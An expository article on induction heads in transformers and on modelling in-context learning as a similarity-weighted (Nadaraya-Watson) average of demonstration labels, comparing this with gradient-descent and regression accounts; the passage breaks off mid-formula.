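# Induction heads as a model of in-context learning: predicting by a similarity-weighted average of context labels

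## In-context learning, attention and the induction head

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and then reaches another "Mrs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described these heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that the same heads might be responsible for most of what language models of any size learn from their prompts.

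Induction heads have remained a standard example ever since. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally, and uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters. They appeal partly because the circuit is simple enough to summarize in one formula, a similarity-weighted average of the labels in the prompt. Judging that formula requires some knowledge of how a transformer moves information.

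### Two things called in-context learning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position it produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

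A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the prompt can still change its predictions. In the prompt "plum: 1, carrot: 2, pear: 1, leek: 2, cherry:", the first four items are demonstrations, each an input with its label, and "cherry" is the test input, which the model has to label. Nothing a model could have learned about cherries in training links them to the number 1, so a model that reliably answers 1 must be using the demonstrations, which is called in-context learning. Answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, with no examples in the prompt, is in-weights learning, because the association comes from training.

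Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different measurements. The more common one is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gets a test input right after seeing several demonstrations of the task. Olsson and colleagues used the other, which doesn't require a task. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, so their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A score of −0.4 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

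A model can do well on the second measure, falling loss, by using the fact that the Dursleys' name recurs in a chapter about them. Whether the same ability lets it sort cherries from carrots is an empirical question. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the second measure "token-loss difference" because they found that disabling a set of heads can hurt one measure much more than the other. Most of the original evidence for induction heads is about falling loss, while the weighted-average formula is about demonstrations.

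### How attention moves information

A transformer first turns each token into a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so each position holds a running sum called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel in which one layer writes information into some of the dimensions and a later layer can read it. The stream is wide enough (hundreds of dimensions in small models, tens of thousands in large ones) for a position to hold information about other tokens as well as its own.

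Attention layers do the moving between positions. (The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately.) An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) is the softmax of the dot products between the query at $i$ and the available keys:

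$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}$$

The head then adds to position $i$ the weighted sum of the values, passed through a fourth matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Exponentiating makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. The exponential also exaggerates differences between the dot products. If the dot products over four positions are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first position gets an attention weight of about 0.95 and each of the others about 0.02.

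The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable enough that one can freeze a model's attention weights and study the copying alone. The separation is especially clear in an induction head, because the copied token has almost no effect on where the head attends.

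### The two-head circuit

Suppose the text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again: [A][B] … [A]. The circuit that predicts B needs two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the previous token and copies that token's identity into a spare part of the residual stream. After this layer, the position holding B also contains the information that A came before it.

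The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second A, its query encodes "A". It computes its keys from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position encodes the preceding token instead of the token at that position. The query therefore matches the key at B, which follows the first A. The head attends to B, and its value and output matrices raise the logit of the attended token, making B more probable as the next token.

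In symbols, let $e(t)$ be the vector for token $t$ and let $P$ be the matrix through which the previous-token head writes. In the idealised circuit, the stream after the first layer is

$$x_j = e(t_j) + P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

and the induction head's score for position $j$, as seen from the current position $i$, is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = e(t_i)^\top M\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $M$ collects $P$ and the query and key matrices. Exact copying needs an $M$ that gives a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low one otherwise. Nothing in the expression forces the match to be all or nothing, though, and an $M$ that gives intermediate scores to similar tokens turns the copy into a similarity-weighted average.

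Elhage and colleagues found this circuit by examining the weights of a two-layer model with attention layers but no MLPs. Only one first-layer head fed substantially into the second layer, and it attended mainly to the previous token. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The circuit's second-layer heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When the current token has not occurred before, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

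A later paper, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), separates the two roles more directly. In its small transformers, accuracy on an in-context task reached 99.99% after a sudden drop in loss that coincided with the formation of induction circuits. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's attention and values unchanged, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. By the end of training, then, the first-layer heads affected the answer almost entirely through the second layer.

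In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another way to build an induction head. In this version, an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and fetches its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. The behaviour is the same, but the earlier head's output feeds into the induction head's query instead of its key.

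### Why one attention layer is not enough

A head in the first layer computes its attention score from two tokens, the current one and the one it might attend to. To perform induction on the sequence A B … A, the head at the second A would have to favour B because A came before it, but the vector at B does not yet contain that information. A head in the second layer can do this only because the first layer has already added this information to the vector at B.

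One-layer models instead learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules that if token X appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is Y, then token Z is likely next. Many of these are a crude form of copying, in which a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. Skip-trigrams depend on training statistics about which tokens go together, so they don't help with a pairing that first appears in the prompt. They also produce characteristic errors. For example, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

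Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the dimension of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits of precision. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length $n$, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with $h$ and $m$ fixed and $p$ growing only as the logarithm of $n$.

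The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, Bob has an index and wants the bit at that position, and only Alice may send a message. She does not know the index, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. The proof interleaves their inputs into one sequence. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct answer to the induction task at that last position is the bit Bob wants.

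In a one-layer transformer, a head's output there is one sum over positions divided by another, and both sums split into terms that Alice can compute and terms that Bob can compute. Alice could therefore summarize her half in a few numbers per head, using a total number of bits proportional to $hmp$. She needs at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half of $n$, so $hmp$ must grow with the sequence length.

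The theorem applies to transformers that predict correctly on every possible sequence. It does not show how often a small one-layer model could predict correctly on ordinary text, where skip-trigrams capture some repetition.

### Definition and score

In large models nobody can read the circuit off the weights in this way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens that repeats, and they count a head as an induction head if it has two properties:

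- Prefix matching: from the current token, the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of it.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter here because on real text a head could attend to a plausible next word without having matched anything.

For their prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, took the average attention weight on the positions that induction would pick out, and averaged again over ten such sequences. Yin and Steinhardt use a similar recipe and write it out. They repeat 50 random tokens once, giving $r_1 \dots r_{50}\, r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its twin in the first:

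$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Yin and Steinhardt divide by the total attention, so that the score lies between 0 and 1, and average it over 1,000 random sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over all preceding tokens would score a little over 0.01. Heads' scores form a continuum, so any cutoff is a convention. Yin and Steinhardt use the top 2% of heads in each model.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the two scores can differ a lot. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying. That head takes part in translation between English, French and German. It attends to the word in the earlier language that should come next, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

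### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training, ranging from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at token 50 and at token 500 widened abruptly, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth token of training text. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period. The one-layer models showed neither change. Predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect from induction. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

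Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, so the team also altered the architecture. They made each key a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before, which gives a single layer the information it otherwise lacks to form induction heads. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

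The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation, which means removing a head and measuring what the model loses. The paper reports more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. For small models with MLPs, the paper rates the causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium, and for large models it has only correlational evidence. Ablating the large models was too expensive, and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each were available, compared with 200 of each small model. The paper also gives a rival explanation, that other circuits combining heads across layers might form at the same point in training and account for much of the in-context learning in bigger models.

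"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes a puzzling result. After the abrupt change during training, the in-context learning score stayed at about 0.4 nats in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models are far better at learning tasks from demonstrations, so a score that barely changes with size is a poor proxy for that skill. Later ablations by Yin and Steinhardt support this, showing that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task.

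Induction heads could explain learning from demonstrations, as well as copying, if they can also match tokens that are merely similar. Olsson and colleagues supported this looser hypothesis with examples from their largest model. In one, each line of an invented text paired words from set categories (a month and an animal, or a colour and an animal) and ended with a number for the type of pair. A head that met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, and often skipped lines that shared a word but had the wrong pattern. The team presented these examples as anecdotes and could not trace the circuit behind them.

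Exact matching does not fully explain induction heads, even in two-layer models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His team replaced the attention scores of real heads with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, 99% remained. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

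## The predictor as a weighted average of context labels

An induction head that responds to near matches usually attends to several labels at once, so it outputs a mixture of them. If we idealise each part of the circuit, this mixture reduces to a short formula, the weighted-average predictor.

### From the circuit to the formula

A prompt contains $n$ demonstrations followed by a test input. Let $u_i$ be the vector for the input of demonstration $i$ and $u_*$ the vector for the test input. The label $y_i$ is written as a list with a 1 in the position for that label and zeros elsewhere.

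Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs on such prompts. The test item always repeated one of the items in the prompt. They then simplified the network further and proved, under assumptions about the starting weights and the data, that 19 numbers describe its weights throughout training. Three end up much larger than the rest. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the test item attend to the label that attended to a matching item, and the third sends that label to the output.

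In the derivation, the previous-token head attends from each label to the input before it and copies $u_i$ into the label's position, which then holds both $y_i$ and $u_i$. The formula assumes that the head copies only $u_i$, but in a real model it also copies traces of other tokens, since a softmax never gives one position all of the attention. The idealised prompt also has one position per input, with the label directly after it. Real inputs tend to run over several tokens, often with punctuation before the label. In "plum: 1", the token before the label is a colon, so a head that attends exactly one position back can copy the word's content only if an earlier layer has moved it onto the colon.

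Next, the induction head compares the test input with each copy:

$$\text{score}_i = u_*^\top M\, u_i = \beta\, s(u_*, u_i)$$

Here $s$ measures similarity and $\beta$, the sharpness, is a multiplier. In the simplified network of Muşat and colleagues, $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so $s$ is the plain dot product. (Most transformers also divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension, which $\beta$ can absorb.) As a simplification, the score depends only on the two inputs, and not on the label, the demonstration's place in the prompt or the other demonstrations. This is a real restriction, because the second layer of the simplified network allows twelve kinds of comparison, including a direct one between the test item and the labels, though only one of the twelve grows large.

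The softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, s(u_*, u_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\beta\, s(u_*, u_j))}$$

The sum in the denominator includes only label positions, so the weights on the labels sum to 1 even if nothing in the prompt resembles the test input. A real head can also attend to inputs, punctuation and the token at the start of the text, and induction heads attend to that starting token when there is no match.

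The head then adds up the values at the positions it attends to. The formula takes these values to be the labels themselves, which means that the value and output matrices pass on $y_i$ and drop everything else stored at that position, including the copy of $u_i$. The result is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i$$

Each entry of $\hat{y}$ is the total weight on the demonstrations with a particular label. The entries are non-negative and sum to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. A transformer instead adds the head's output to the logits and applies another softmax, which preserves the labels' order but changes the probabilities. Muşat and colleagues avoid this in their simplified network by training it to output the label's vector directly.

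Nearly a decade earlier, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues had built a classifier around this formula in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). They built the weighted sum into their network, which was not a transformer, and used cosine similarity inside the softmax. They trained the part that turns images into vectors and tested it on classes it had never seen. Given one drawing of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, the network labelled new drawings correctly 98.1% of the time. With twenty characters, its accuracy was 93.8%. Matching raw pixels by cosine similarity scored only 41.7% and 26.7%, so the formula's success depends heavily on the vectors.

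Vinyals and colleagues called it "myopic" to represent each example without regard to the others, as the simplified version above does, since near-identical examples may need finer distinctions than very different ones. Letting the whole set of examples influence each vector made no difference on the handwritten characters. On a harder set of small photographs, with one example for each of five classes, it raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.2%.

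### A regression formula from 1964

Statisticians have known the weighted average since 1964, when E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed it as a way to estimate a function from scattered observations. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, introduces it by way of simpler methods. To guess the function's value at a new point, one could report the value at the nearest known point, or average the values at the $k$ nearest. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator averages over all the known points and gives more weight to the closer ones:

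$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i K(u_*, u_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(u_*, u_j)}$$

The kernel $K$ is a non-negative function that measures how similar two inputs are. Setting $K = \exp(\beta s)$ gives the weighted-average predictor. In attention terms, the new point supplies the query, the known points supply the keys, and their observed values are the values.

A common choice in statistics is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert u_* - u_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how slowly the weight falls off with distance. Attention uses a dot product in place of a distance, and expanding the square shows how the two are related:

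$$-\frac{\lVert u_* - u_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{u_* \cdot u_i}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert u_* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert u_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The term in $\lVert u_* \rVert^2$ is the same for every demonstration, so it cancels in the division. If the demonstration vectors all have the same length, the last term cancels too, and the two methods give identical weights with $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$. If the lengths differ, dot-product attention gives extra weight to longer vectors, whatever the test input is.

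The classical estimator usually takes the distance between inputs as given. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, consider this an important difference from attention, which learns from the labels which features should count towards similarity. But the 1964 formula also allows a learned kernel. Konstantinov, Efremenko and Utkin (2025), in *Survival Analysis as Imprecise Classification with Trainable Kernels*, train the weights of a Nadaraya-Watson estimator to predict the time until an event such as a relapse or a mechanical failure.

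Attention entered machine translation in 2014, but researchers took several years to put the connection in print. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their sum was "akin to a kernel density estimator" if the attention function is a kernel. This is close to the identity, but a kernel density estimator is a method for estimating distributions, not the regression formula. In 2019, Chaudhari, Polatkan and colleagues still explained the idea by analogy with human vision in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*. The same year, in *A Tutorial on Attention in Deep Learning*, Smola and Zhang described attention as a way to bring nonparametric models, which keep the data and use it for each prediction, into deep learning.

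Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, then presented the transformer's attention as a kernel smoother, another name for this kind of weighted average. Shalizi arrived at the same interpretation in March 2023, looked for predecessors and concluded that the 2019 paper "seems to be the first published statement of this result". By then, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) already described Nadaraya-Watson regression as an early precursor of attention.

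The identity that Tsai and colleagues and Shalizi describe holds for every attention head, so it is not specific to induction. In an ordinary head, the key and the value at a position come from the same token, and the head smooths over tokens. The previous-token head copies each input to the position of its label. The induction head can then use the input as the key and the label as the value, so its smoothing becomes regression on the demonstrations.

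### From averaging to copying

Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations, whose similarities to the test input are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and whose labels are A, B and B. The closest demonstration favours A, but B is more common. The sharpness decides between them:

| Sharpness β | Attention weights | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
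| 3 | 0.61, 0.33, 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At β = 0 the similarities have no effect, and the prediction is the share of each label in the prompt. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this plain average perhaps the world's "dumbest" estimator. At β = 1 the closest demonstration, labeled A, has the largest weight, but the two labeled B still have more weight combined. A overtakes B at a β of about 1.6. As β grows further, the prediction approaches the label of the closest demonstration.

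Copying and averaging are therefore two ends of one scale. The textbook induction head is at the copying end. Its β is large, and its similarity is high for identical tokens and low for all others. It still averages when several earlier tokens tie for the highest similarity. If the current token has occurred three times before, followed twice by one word and once by another, the predictor gives the first word a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3.

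How large β must be for copying depends on the other demonstrations. The ratio of two weights is $\exp(\beta(s_i - s_j))$, so only differences in similarity matter. If the nearest match leads every other demonstration by at least $\delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\beta\delta}}$$

Guaranteeing the nearest match a weight of 0.9 when $\delta$ is 0.2 requires a β of about 14 with three demonstrations and about 46 with a thousand. The required β grows only with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, but a head that copies reliably from a short prompt may still average several labels together in a long one.

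The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the similarities, because doubling every similarity has the same effect as doubling β. Vinyals and colleagues write their formula with no multiplier, which amounts to β = 1. Because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, their formula can give the single correct example a weight of at most 0.65 when there are five examples and 0.28 when there are twenty. Their network could still be right more than 90% of the time with such fairly flat weights, because the correct label only needs more weight than any other.

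The softmax at a transformer's output makes the sharpness even harder to infer from its predictions. At β = 1 in the example above, the head gives B 0.56 and A 0.44. If it adds these numbers directly to the logits, B's share of the combined probability of A and B is 0.53. If the output matrix first multiplies them by 10, B's share is 0.77, although the attention weights haven't changed.

How sharp the weighting should be depends on the task. When the test item exactly repeats an item in the prompt and the labels are reliable, as in the experiments of Muşat and colleagues, giving weight to the other items doesn't help. When labels are noisy, averaging over several items can help. Suppose there are two possible labels, each label in the prompt is independently wrong with probability 0.2, and three demonstrations are equally relevant. Copying one of their labels gives the right answer 80% of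 the time, while an equal average of the three favours the right answer about 90% of the time.

An exercise in *Dive into Deep Learning* points to a problem with choosing the sharpness from data. If we score the estimator on the same observations it averages, each observation is its own nearest match, so infinite sharpness gives zero error however noisy the labels are. To avoid this, we have to leave out each observation when predicting its label. Training a transformer to predict the test input's label does this automatically, because that label is not among the demonstrations.

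### What an average cannot do

Several consequences follow from the form of the formula, whatever the similarity and the sharpness are.

The weighted-average predictor gives zero probability to any label that isn't in the prompt. Given "Japan: Tokyo, Kenya: Nairobi, France:", it can answer only Tokyo or Nairobi, so a model that answers Paris must be using something else. Experiments with labels missing from the prompt rely on this. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the predictor to take its labels from the prompt because it can then use labels that did not appear in training.

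The order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the prediction, because a sum is the same in any order. The circuit uses positions to pair each input with its label, but not after that. Vinyals and colleagues therefore treat their examples as a set. Language models may well be sensitive to order, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

Each copy of a demonstration counts in full, so repeating it $k$ times has the same effect as raising its similarity by $\ln k / \beta$. In the example with labels A, B and B, A gets much more weight than B at β = 10, but B gets more if the demonstration with similarity 0.7 appears eight times. This is reasonable if the eight are separate observations that happen to agree, but not if someone has pasted the same line eight times.

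Finally, when the labels are numerical, the prediction always lies between the smallest and largest label in the prompt, because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose the demonstrations follow the rule $y = 2x$ at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, so the labels are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the test input is $x = 5$. A straight line through the demonstrations gives 10, but the weighted average cannot exceed 6. A Gaussian kernel gives 5.84 with bandwidth 1 and 3.89 with bandwidth 3. As the bandwidth grows, the prediction approaches 3, the plain average of the labels.

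A language model treats the labels as tokens, so the formula gives probabilities for "0", "2", "4" and "6" rather than a number between them. With bandwidth 1, "6" gets a probability of 0.92 and "4" gets most of the rest. The formula cannot produce the answer 10, whether it treats the labels as numbers or as tokens.

The average also does badly at the edge of the demonstrated range. At $x = 3$, where the prompt gives the answer as 6, a bandwidth of 1 yields 4.96 because all the other demonstrations lie on one side and pull the estimate down. More data would help. *Dive into Deep Learning* cites a 1982 proof by Mack and Silverman that the Nadaraya-Watson estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true function as observations accumulate, provided the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee only covers regions where observations keep arriving, so extra demonstrations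 between 0 and 3 don't help with a test input at 5.

### Averaging against fitting a rule

In another account of in-context learning, transformers can infer the rule behind the demonstrations and apply it to the test input. Studies of this idea often use prompts with a hidden linear rule. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a new random vector $w$ and sets each label to $y_i = u_i \cdot w$, sometimes with noise. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, places two well-known works in this setting: Garg and colleagues' (2022) experiments on simple classes of functions and von Oswald and colleagues' (2023) interpretation of in-context learning as gradient descent.

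The setting is useful because statisticians already know the best answers. Without noise, and with enough varied demonstrations, least squares recovers $w$ exactly. If the entries of $w$ and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the best prediction under squared error comes, as Zhao explains, from ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the estimate of $w$ towards zero. It picks the $w$ that makes this sum smallest and multiplies it by the test input:

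$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - u_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the entries of $w$, so noisier labels lead to more shrinkage.

Gradient descent approaches such a solution in small steps, and its first step looks very much like attention. Starting from $w = 0$ with step size $\eta$, one step on the squared error gives the prediction

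$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_* \cdot u_i)\, y_i$$

This is a sum of the labels, each multiplied by its input's similarity to the test input. Unlike the weighted-average predictor, it has no softmax, so the multipliers can be negative and need not sum to 1, and the prediction can fall outside the range of the labels. For $y = 2x$ with the test input at 5, a step size of 2/7 gives the four labels multipliers of 0, 0.36, 0.71 and 1.07, which sum to 2.14, and the prediction is 10. With a step size of 0.1, the first three steps give predictions of 3.5, 5.8 and 7.3, and later predictions approach 10. In a transformer, successive layers could carry out successive steps.

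The correspondence is for linear attention, which omits the softmax, and Zhao states it informally as a result about what suitably chosen weights can compute. It does not establish that a language model with ordinary softmax attention ends up with such weights. Zhao also reports that trained transformers can implement a more elaborate version of these updates, in which a learned matrix rescales the steps to suit inputs typical of the training tasks. The same matrix can slow or even harm learning on other kinds of input.

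Least squares also predicts with a weighted sum of the labels. When a straight line with an intercept is fitted to the four points of $y = 2x$ and evaluated at $x = 5$, the labels 0, 2, 4 and 6 get weights of −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. These sum to 1, like attention weights, but two are negative, which allows the prediction to be 10, above every label. Averaging and line fitting therefore differ only in which weights they allow. Neither depends on the order of the demonstrations, and both count duplicates, although on noise-free data an extra copy changes the average but not the line. A model that ignores order could therefore be doing either, and predictions outside the range of the labels distinguish the two much better.

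Locally weighted regression, which Craig and Tibshirani discuss alongside attention, uses the similarity weights to fit a separate line for each test input instead of averaging the labels. If the demonstrations follow $y = 2x$ and the test input is 5, it predicts 10 at any bandwidth, because every demonstration lies on that line.

Craig and Tibshirani's method fits a weighted linear model for each test point and blends it with a model of the whole dataset. They compared it with several alternatives, including nearest-neighbour averaging, on 12 public datasets. Averaging had a larger error than their method on 11 datasets, and on six it did worse than a single linear model for all the data. The two methods measured similarity differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of averaging rather than fitting. In two of their four simulations, nearest-neighbour averaging did slightly better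 than their method.

The limits of an average apply to a single head, but Shalizi notes that a layer with several heads can form linear combinations of several kernel smoothers. At $x = 5$ in the earlier example, a head with bandwidth 1 outputs 5.84 and a head with bandwidth 3 outputs 3.89. A layer that doubles the first output and subtracts the second gives about 7.8, which is higher than any weighted average of the labels could be. A prediction outside the range of the labels would therefore be evidence against the weighted-average predictor as a description of the whole model, but individual heads might still compute such averages.

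The choice of task also strongly affects which account looks right. Muşat and colleagues draw items and labels independently of each other, so their prompts contain no rule to fit, and looking up the matching item is the best any model can do. In prompts with a hidden linear rule, the test input is usually new, and a model that only averages labels wastes most of the information in the demonstrations. Ordinary text contains both kinds of regularity, so results from small networks trained on either task don't settle what a language model does.

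## How similarity between inputs sets the weights

The weighted-average predictor works with any measure of similarity. An induction head measures similarity using two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. $W_Q$ maps the test input $u_*$ to a query $q = W_Q u_*$, and $W_K$ maps each demonstration's input $u_i$ to a key $k_i = W_K u_i$ at the position of its label. Each demonstration's weight is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, q \cdot k_i)$.

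### When attention is a Gaussian kernel

The earlier expansion of the squared distance works for queries and keys too. The query's length cancels, which leaves a Gaussian factor and a factor for the key's length:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert q - k_i\rVert^2\right)\, \exp\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert k_i\rVert^2\right)$$

When all keys have the same length, the weights depend only on the Gaussian, which has variance $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ its standard deviation is about 0.32, and a key at that distance from the query gets 61% as much weight as a key equal to the query.

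The equivalence fails when keys differ in length. Suppose two keys are equally far from the query, and their squared lengths are 1.5 and 1. At β = 10, the longer key gets $\exp(10 \times 0.5 / 2)$, or about 12, times as much weight as the shorter one, as if the prompt contained its demonstration twelve times. A long key can even get more weight than a key identical to the query. With a query at (1, 0), the identical key scores 1, but a key at (1.2, 0.5) scores 1.2 and gets 7.4 times the weight. This effect may be useful, since a model could use key length to mark demonstrations that are informative whatever the test input is.

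In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) assume that all input vectors have length one. They consider this reasonable because most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the vectors. But transformers usually normalize a vector before multiplying it by the key matrix, which can stretch some vectors more than others. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a particular head's keys have similar lengths.

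A deeper transformer can avoid the problem by computing the distances explicitly. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, construct a five-layer network that does this. The first four layers compute and store the squared distance from the test input to each demonstration, and the last layer uses the stored values as attention scores. The output equals the Gaussian-kernel average exactly, for inputs of any length. The construction needs a number of heads proportional to the prompt length times the input dimension, so it proves that such a transformer exists but gives little evidence about what training produces.

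Shen and colleagues also trained transformers on smooth functions over the surface of a sphere and compared the last layer's attention with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with four demonstrations and fell to 0.67 with 32. This is only moderate evidence that the attention weights follow a Gaussian, because any weighting that decreases with distance would correlate with one, and a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. But they compared every network with a kernel of the same width, so some of the mismatch could come from the width rather than the shape.

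### Which features count

In terms of the original inputs, the similarity is $u_*^\top M\, u_i$, where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which features matter. Suppose each input has two features, category and colour, with values of 1 or −1. The test input is (1, 1). One of the two demonstrations shares its category, (1, −1), and the other shares its colour, (−1, 1). If $M$ multiplies category by 1 and colour by 0.1, the scores are 0.9 and −0.9, and at β = 1 the demonstration with the same category gets 86% of the weight. If we swap the two multipliers, the one with the same colour gets 86%.

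A fixed geometric distance can't select the features that matter for the label. It counts every feature according to its scale, so when most features are unrelated to the label, the nearest demonstrations are near mainly because of those unrelated features. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, studied whether softmax attention can learn to ignore such features. Their model is a single attention head whose tokens already combine each input with its label, so it doesn't need a previous-token head. In each training task, the label is a linear function of the input with new coefficients, but it depends only on the input's position along a few directions that are the same across tasks.

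Collins and colleagues proved that the best $M$ treats the relevant directions equally and discards all the others. The proof covers symmetric matrices up to a certain size, and it requires either noise-free labels or exactly two demonstrations. Their experiments went beyond these conditions, using ten-dimensional inputs with two relevant directions, 50 slightly noisy demonstrations, and labels that could be quadratic or cosine functions. Softmax attention still learned the relevant directions, while linear attention, which omits the softmax, learned no meaningful structure in these tasks.

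A single head applies the same $M$ to every prompt, because its weights stay fixed after training. If colour determines the label in one prompt and category does in another, no single $M$ suits both, so earlier layers would have to change the vectors in response to the labels. Craig and Tibshirani's method instead learns a new similarity measure from each dataset. They first tried a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of ridge regression coefficients, which gives more weight to the more predictive features but can't represent interactions between them. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, worked much better. With the forest, they count two data points as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final group.

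The learned similarity need not be symmetric, either. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

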